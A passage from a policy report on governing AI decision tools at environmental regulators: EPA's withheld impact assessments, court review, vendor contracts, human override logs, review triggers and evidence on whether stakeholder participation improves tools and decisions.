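Canada's directive fits environmental tools best because it counts effects on "the ongoing sustainability of an ecosystem" when setting a system's risk level. The American definition of "high-impact" covers human health, critical infrastructure and valuable government assets, but does not mention harm to nature. A federal quota tool would not be high-impact just because its quotas starved terns. The American rules do not apply to the Delaware Bay model because ASMFC is a body of states, not a federal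 agency.

### The dispute over EPA's impact assessments

In March 2026, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and the Free Information Group filed a Freedom of Information Act request for EPA's records on AI in chemical assessments, including records on tools used to screen seven chemicals. According to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026), EPA found only its published inventory and the final impact assessments for its high-impact tools. It withheld the assessments and said it had no records in 13 other categories. The groups announced an appeal on September 15. It is unclear whether EPA has decided it. The law normally gives EPA 20 working days to decide, after which the groups can sue.

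EPA relied on the deliberative process privilege, which lets staff speak frankly by protecting advice and drafts that come before a decision. The privilege does not cover the decision itself. In 2021 the Supreme Court let federal wildlife agencies withhold draft opinions on an EPA rule because the agencies had not treated the drafts as their final view.

EPA can argue that an impact assessment is advice to the official who decides whether to deploy a tool. However, PEER quotes EPA as calling the documents "final", and the OMB memorandum requires each assessment to include the signature of the official who accepts the risk. That signature looks much more like a decision than advice. The internal reviewer's comments fit the privilege better. Agencies must also generally release facts that they can separate from protected advice, which should include at least some of the descriptions of data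 and test results.

EPA has a stronger reason to keep parts of the hazardous-waste assessment secret, since details of the ranking could help a firm avoid inspection. It could remove those details and release the rest. The Labor Department also keeps its assessments private. FedScoop reports that it stores its assessment form in a "secure repository".

### When courts review AI-assisted decisions

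Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules that agencies wrote with AI's help, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a Bloomberg report. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments. Chemnick (2025), in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*, reports that EPA said it might use AI to help read and answer comments on some rules. At the time, EPA was preparing to repeal its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

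The officials are concerned that the Administrative Procedure Act requires reasoned decisions, while nobody can generally explain how current AI systems reach their conclusions. This concern is too broad, because courts judge the reasons an agency gives, and a rule with sound published reasons doesn't become unlawful just because software sorted the comments. The risk is greater if the software misses a significant objection and the agency never answers it, or if the rule depends on a model's output that the agency can't justify.

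In 1994 a federal appeals court rejected EPA's decision to class a chemical called MDI as a high-risk air pollutant, because EPA had relied on a general model of how pollutants spread that did not fit MDI's known behaviour. A regulator using a learned tool would face the same question about whether its simulated environment fits the real one, and would find it hard to answer without records of what the modellers assumed and tested.

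Ranking tools rarely face this kind of review, because American courts usually let agencies decide whom to investigate. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell asks how EPA will record AI's influence on inspection priorities, and what opportunity regulated companies will have to understand and reproduce the results. Residents near a factory that inspectors never visit have the same questions, but they are even less likely to get a court to hear their case, so they depend more on what the agency publishes.

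### Vendors' secrets and independent reviewers

In a memorandum, Vought tells agencies to release custom-built AI code where practicable, unless a contract prevents it, so an agency can lose the ability to publish by signing a poor contract. Vought also advises agencies to keep rights to their data and avoid depending on one vendor. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes a companion memorandum on buying AI.

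Vought suggests that if the agency can't inspect the code, it should submit test cases and observe the outputs. This works well for the simplest fishery tool, because 21 test cases, one at every 5,000 tonnes from zero to 100,000, would trace the quota curve closely enough to reveal most faults. A tool with six inputs would need a million test cases to cover every combination at ten levels each, and a thorough check could be unaffordable if the vendor charged for each case. Even a complete set of outputs would not show which reward function produced them.

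Secrecy can also expose an agency to lawsuits. Houston teachers claimed that their school district had violated their right to due process because they could not check performance scores that a vendor had calculated with a secret formula. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the claim to proceed. A fishing crew that lost its licence because of a score it could not check might make a similar argument.

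A regulator should settle the terms of access to an AI tool before signing the contract. The contract should let named reviewers run the tool, publish their findings and see its full version history. It should also require the vendor to give notice of every update and to leave a copy of the software with a third party in case the vendor closes. If a vendor refuses, the regulator may do better to buy a simpler tool that outsiders can check.

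Reviewers need money as well as access. The federal memorandum requires a reviewer from inside the agency, who may know the tool well but has the same employer as its developers. *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Maslin, 2025) lists EPA's outside contacts, which include other agencies, two universities, Microsoft and Amazon, but no residents' or environmental groups. In the Delaware Bay dispute, an environmental law organisation had to commission its own review.

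EPA already has a better arrangement for toxic waste. Its technical assistance program gives community groups near the worst sites initial grants of up to $50,000 to hire independent advisers. A regulator could fund reviews of learned tools the same way and let the panel, or the groups with the most to lose, choose the reviewer.

### Who may overrule the tool

Someone has to be able to reject a recommendation or switch the tool off. Maslin gives the chief AI officer at EPA the power to shut down a system that breaks the federal rules. The same officer decides whether to waive those rules for a particular tool, and the OMB memorandum makes chief AI officers responsible for promoting AI. An official with all these duties has some reason to keep a doubtful tool running. Letting the panel or an outside reviewer demand a pause would reduce this conflict of interest.

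The official who sets the quota should be free to depart from the tool's recommendation in individual decisions, but should publish the reasons, the expected effect and an end date. Suppose the tool recommends 7,100 tonnes and the director allows 3,000 because eelgrass, which the model leaves out, has died across the nursery grounds. The log would record the eelgrass survey, the 4,100 tonnes cut from the recommended quota and the date when the director will reconsider.

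An official who accepts a recommendation should give reasons too. Bridget Dooling, a legal scholar quoted in the National Law Review, says that having a "human in the loop" is "an impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public". An official's signature achieves little if they have neither the time nor the information to disagree.

Over several years, the log becomes evidence about the tool. If officials have always accepted its recommendations, as with the duck seasons, the model may be good, or nobody may feel able to challenge it. If officials keep overruling the tool in the same direction, as the Horseshoe Crab Management Board has, the reward function or the model probably leaves out something they care about. They should say what it is so that the panel can decide whether to include it.

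### When to reopen the design

A fixed review date is useful, but some problems can't wait for it. Numerical triggers for an earlier review need careful arithmetic. Suppose the fishery's survey has a typical error of 4,000 tonnes and nothing else disturbs the forecast. If the model is right, the forecast will be off by more than 8,000 tonnes in only about one year in 20, so 8,000 tonnes seems a sensible trigger.

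Suppose the growth rate r has halved from 0.4 to 0.2. At a stock of 62,500 tonnes, the fish grow by about 4,700 tonnes a year less than forecast, which is half the expected growth. This shortfall would set off the alarm in only about one year in five. Averaging the misses over four years reduces the typical error to 2,000 tonnes, so the regulator could set an alarm at 4,000 tonnes without getting more false alarms. This alarm would detect the halved growth rate about 63% of the time, but the regulator would have to wait four years for the first full average. A regulator could use both alarms, one for sudden changes and the other for gradual ones.

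After an alarm, analysts can correct a data error or re-estimate r without more meetings, as long as they record the change and show the panel the new quotas. Changes to the reward function, the range of a score or the list of actions should always go back to the panel, because each can change who gains and who loses.

Vought's memorandum requires federal agencies to reassess a high-impact tool after a significant modification, meaning one that makes earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. Agencies must also let the public submit feedback "where appropriate", and the memorandum suggests a comment form as one method. It does not require a new consultation when a tool's objective changes.

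The people affected by a tool can change while the tool stays the same. If the families who fish from the shore organise and ask to join the panel, the regulator should reopen the design without waiting for the third-year review, because the panel chose the current weights without hearing from them.

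## Judging whether participation improved the tool and the decision

Reopening a tool's design takes up more of the panel's evenings and costs the regulator more money, so both should want to know whether the first round helped. Participation can succeed in several ways, and success in one is weak evidence of success in another.

| Outcome | How to measure it in the fishery | What remains unknown |
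|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | Compare its forecasts with stock surveys the modellers have not seen | Whether the tool has the right goal |
| Participants' learning | Have members draw causal maps before and after | Whether what they learned changed the tool |
| Trust | Ask members and other residents the same questions before and after | Whether the tool deserves it |
| Agreement | Ask each member privately for a preferred quota, before and after | Whether people outside the panel agree |
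| Adoption | Count how often the director follows the recommendation | Whether following it was wise |
| State of nature | Track the fish stock and tern chicks for years | Whether the tool caused the change |

Managers adopted the Atlantic herring rule, but the stock has not recovered. In Delaware Bay, nobody who answered the final poll opposed the new red knot curve, but their lack of opposition is not evidence that more red knots will come. Aminpour and colleagues found that pooled maps can match scientific knowledge, but they did not measure whether any manager used the maps.

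### Evidence from 307 environmental decisions

*Learning in participatory environmental governance* (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest dataset on this question, built by a research group at Leuphana University in Germany. The group found more than 2,000 published case studies of public environmental decisions in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Only 639 had enough detail to use, and the group drew 307 of them at random. Three trained readers scored each case independently, mostly on scales from 0 to 4. The cases include both ordinary administrative decisions and long negotiations, which allows a comparison between more and less participation.

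The main score measures the environmental standard of the written decision, such as a plan, permit or law. Zero means no change from business as usual, 4 is close to the best achievable result for nature, and −4 is close to the worst. A strong plan would therefore score well even if nobody carried it out.

The table lists the statistically significant links. A figure of 0.2 means that when a feature is one standard deviation higher, the outcome is 0.2 standard deviations higher, with the other features held equal. A standard deviation measures the typical spread between cases.

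| Feature of the process | Reasoned discussion | Participants' knowledge and skills | New knowledge in the decision | Environmental standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to shape the decision | 0.18 | – | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Structured methods, such as facilitation | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.46 | – |
| Amount of communication | 0.31 | – | −0.16 | – |
| Trust | 0.24 | 0.23 | – | 0.20 |
| Willingness to cooperate | – | 0.21 | – | 0.19 |
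| Representation of people outside government | – | – | – | – |

Structured methods were most strongly linked to learning, but only power, trust and cooperation were linked to stronger decisions. Newig and colleagues had expected learning to improve the environmental standard, and it seemed to when the calculation left out the other features. When those features were included, the links with learning disappeared, and adding all three measures of learning raised the share of variation explained only from 34% to 35%. For a learned decision tool, this suggests that a well-run workshop will teach people about the fishery but may not change the quota unless they also have some control over the reward function.

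These are correlations, and agencies choose when to invite participation. Suppose 100 keen agencies make decisions that score 3, and 100 reluctant ones make decisions that score 1, whether or not they invite participation. If 80 of the keen agencies and 20 of the reluctant ones invite it, decisions made with participation will average 2.6 and the rest 1.4, even though participation had no effect.

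When Jager, Challies and colleagues controlled for the responsible authority's own environmental goals in *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?* (2019), most of the links between participation and strong decisions largely disappeared, but the effect of giving participants influence over the decision remained. That influence was still the most stable predictor in the group's 2023 analysis of 305 cases, which used the same control. This time, intensive communication also predicted stronger conservation measures, but not stronger protection of human health.

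The same control can't remove every difference between cases. If an agency invites participation only where people already trust each other, its decisions will be better partly because of that trust. Few cases in the dataset combine a lot of delegated power with little discussion, so it is hard to tell what delegating power would achieve without much discussion. Published cases may also be unusual, since researchers are less likely to study a process that fizzled out.

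Who takes part also affects the result, though not always as advocates of participation hope. Jager and colleagues found weaker environmental decisions where interests that wanted to exploit the resource were better represented. Representation of ordinary citizens made no significant difference to conservation but was associated with better results for health. A regulator might still include the fishing fleet on a panel because its members have a lot to lose, but it should not assume that a larger panel will protect fish better.

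The role of learning is less settled than the table suggests. *Pathways to Implementation* (2020) analyses the same 307 cases with a different statistical model, in which participation works partly by bringing people's views together and building their capacity. The two analyses probably disagree partly because they use different models. Closer study of a few cases supports the more sceptical reading. In *Understanding Learning in Water Governance*, Kochskämper (2021) followed eight participatory planning processes in three countries under the European Union's water law. Participants came to understand the problems better, but what they learned hardly affected how effective the results were. She also studied five adaptive management projects in northern Germany, where people could learn a good deal about ecology without the environment improving.

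### Evaluations of group model building

Research on group model building focuses on its effects on participants. *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), a review by Rouwette and colleagues, covered 107 cases, most of them described individually and in ways that made them hard to compare. *Evaluation of group model building in a strategy implementation context* (Scott, Cavana and colleagues, 2012) lists the main benefits found in that review as better communication, insight, consensus and commitment to the result.

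The evidence had improved by the time Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016) published a later review, *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*. They counted at least 45 quantitative studies, including controlled experiments and before-and-after measurements, and found some evidence that the method supports communication and consensus better than ordinary facilitation does. Nobody had compared it with other structured ways of working through a problem, so these studies can't help a regulator choose between group model building and, say, structured decision making. There was also little evidence on when to use each of the method's techniques.

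In *Group Model Building Wins*, Dwyer and Stave (2008) directly compared two Las Vegas teams that worked on urban growth over the same two years, one with group model building and the other with more traditional facilitation. They concluded in favour of group model building. Following real teams for two years is far more realistic than a laboratory task, but with only one team on each side, a better chair or more patient members could have produced the same difference.

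Much of this research relies on participants' opinions, which can become more favorable for reasons unrelated to quality. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2018), in *Interpersonal Success Factors for Strategy Implementation*, suggest that their promising survey results may partly reflect the "IKEA effect", the tendency to value something more after helping to assemble it. A crew member who spent ten evenings on the reward function may like it for that reason. Something similar could explain a result from four UNESCO biosphere reserves. According to *How do environmental governance processes shape evaluation of outcomes by stakeholders?*, people who joined more activities rated the process more highly and, in turn, rated the outcomes more highly. They may have known more about the outcomes, or felt loyal to a process they had enjoyed.

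*Assessing the efficacy of a group model building workshop* (2020) compares the results of several community workshops with interviews held beforehand, so the researchers did not have to ask participants whether they thought they had learned. To study lasting effects, Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2014), in *Mechanisms for Understanding Mental Model Change in Group Model Building*, went back to participants whose thinking still seemed different in delayed evaluations. Such checks matter most when organisers evaluate their own workshop, because they have an interest in a good result and usually write their report soon after the last session, when enthusiasm is highest.

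### An algorithm for sharing out donated food

An experiment at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, comes closer to learned decision tools. The charity's volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the people involved design an algorithm to recommend recipients.

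The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each chose 40 to 50 times between two imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and other factors. A program used these choices to learn each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who finished the process, ten said the learned model represented them better and five chose their own rule. In a test on 50 new choices, the learned models predicted people's answers about 83% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the written rules.

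For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients. The lowest-ranked recipient gets no points, the next gets one, and so on up the list. A member of staff then sees the recipients with the most points overall and makes the final decision. Participants thought some groups should count for more, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. With three staff and eight recipient organisations, each staff member had about 15% of the vote and each organisation 3%. The people who eat the food had no vote. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the service worked.

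The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with what the staff had done.

| | Staff | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal shares, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
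| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly than the staff had and sent more of them to poor areas, without longer drives. This is a clear improvement, though the test applied only some of the constraints that the staff had faced. The result is much weaker evidence that participation helped. Choosing recipients at random spread donations even more evenly, with an inequality score of 32, so that gain did not require a year of workshops. A programmer who put poverty and distance into a formula without consulting anyone might have matched the other gains, but the researchers did not compare the algorithm with such a formula.

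Trust rose among most of those who took part. In interviews, all the participants said they trusted the charity and the algorithm more because the charity had been open and had included several groups. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had found the decisions hard to make themselves. One volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food. Showing people each other's models can therefore reveal disagreement, which is useful even if it lowers trust. But the researchers were asking about a process they had designed, eight of the 23 participants had dropped out, and volunteers who never took part might have felt differently.

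Some of the most useful findings had little to do with the final algorithm. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that many gave equal weight to recipients' needs. They also found that they disagreed about whether to favour larger organisations. One manager wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but favoured short trips when she chose between examples. She decided that her choices reflected what mattered in practice. A panel setting a reward function could likewise get different weights from the same person depending on how it asks, so it should try more than one method.

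The study ended before the charity started using the algorithm. Food Rescue Hero's *People over algorithms* describes a current platform for food charities that suggests recipients based on several factors, including the time since they last received a donation. Whether the platform includes any participant's model is unclear.

The method would transfer most easily to selecting sites for inspection, which also involves many similar choices. Quotas are harder for several reasons. Giving bread to one pantry today barely affects tomorrow's choices, so researchers could test the algorithm on old records. A different quota would have left a different number of fish, and old records can't show what would have happened next. The participants in the food donation study also broadly agreed about whom they wanted to help, and Lee and colleagues note that they have not tested the method where opinions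 are polarised. They argue that lying about one's priorities would be nearly pointless because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. But a crew member knows exactly which quota would rise if they gave living fish a lower weight, so they could have a reason to lie.

### An evaluation a regulator could run

Almost no study compares a machine-learning tool designed with stakeholders to one designed without them. Such a study needs a project in which participants can change the model itself, and Delgado and colleagues found few such projects. A regulator starting a new project could produce this evidence for a small part of the project's cost, provided it plans the evaluation before the first meeting.

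The evaluation should begin with baseline measures, taken before the panel meets the modellers. Panel members and similar people without seats each draw a causal map, name a preferred quota and answer questions about trust. If trust rises from 40 to 60 points out of 100 on the panel and from 40 to 52 elsewhere, perhaps because catches were good that year, participation accounts for only about eight points of the rise. When more people volunteer than there are seats, assigning them by lot makes the two groups easier to compare.

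The regulator also needs a version of the tool built without participants. A separate team should get the same data, software, budget and deadline, because otherwise the extra months of work could explain any improvement. Analysts can then swap parts between the two tools to find which ones cause any difference. Suppose the separate team rewards only catch and leaves out the harm from spring trawling, while the panel adds a spring closure and gives each tonne left in the sea a weight of 0.1. Each cell in the table gives the steady yearly catch and the stock that the tool would predict.

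| | Reward for catch only | Reward for catch and living fish |
|---|---|---|
| Separate team's simulated environment | 7,500 tonnes caught, 50,000 in the sea | 6,667 caught, 66,667 in the sea |
| Panel's simulated environment, with the closure | 10,000 caught, 50,000 in the sea | 9,375 caught, 62,500 in the sea |

The panel's complete tool is projected to produce 1,875 more tonnes of catch than the separate team's tool, and 12,500 more tonnes of living fish. All the extra catch comes from the crews' knowledge of the spawning grounds, though the panel's members might credit the reward they negotiated. The new reward alone would have reduced the catch.

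These figures are only forecasts, and the gain is real only if the crews are right about trawling. A tool also tends to perform well in the simulation it was trained in. An outside reviewer should therefore test all four versions in a simulation that neither team built, and check the main disagreement against surveys from a trial closure. Scoring the versions with the panel's reward function would be as unfair as testing them in one team's simulation, because the panel's tool is designed to do well on that function.

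Blind scoring can help to show whether people prefer what the panel's tool recommends. The regulator picks perhaps 20 situations, including droughts and years with few young fish, and prints the recommendations of the panel's tool and the comparison tool for each in the same format and in random order, with the expected results. The scorers should be crews, processors, birdwatchers and scientists who were not involved in either design. If they prefer the panel's recommendation in 14 of the 20 situations, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because two equally good tools would produce a result at least that favourable to the panel about 6% of the time. Results should also be published for each group, since an overall preference could hide that every processor chose the other tool. A recommendation such as a spring closure might reveal which tool produced it, so the scorers should guess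 at the end which recommendations were the panel's. If most guess correctly, loyalty to the panel may have affected their answers.

Follow-up has to last long enough to detect a change. After a year, the regulator can count how often the director followed the recommendation and repeat the questions about trust and preferred quotas, but effects on the fish stock take longer to appear. Suppose the stock starts at 50,000 tonnes, the spring closure is in force, and the regulator immediately sets the quota at 9,375 tonnes. The stock will eventually approach 62,500 tonnes, but after five years it will have grown by only about 3,100, which is less than the survey's typical error of 4,000. A two-year evaluation would probably find no effect on the stock even if the tool was working perfectly. Comparing the stock's trend with that of a similar fishery nearby would help separate the tool's effect from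 the effect of several warm years.

Someone other than the organisers should run the evaluation and publish the measures before the results are known. A small agency can't afford a second team to build a comparison tool without the panel, but it can ask its analysts to write down, before the first meeting, the reward function, actions and simulated environment they would have used on their own. It can run that draft later at little expense. The draft will be rougher than a finished tool, so a slightly better result from the panel's version would not mean much, but comparing the two would show whether the meetings had changed any recommendations.
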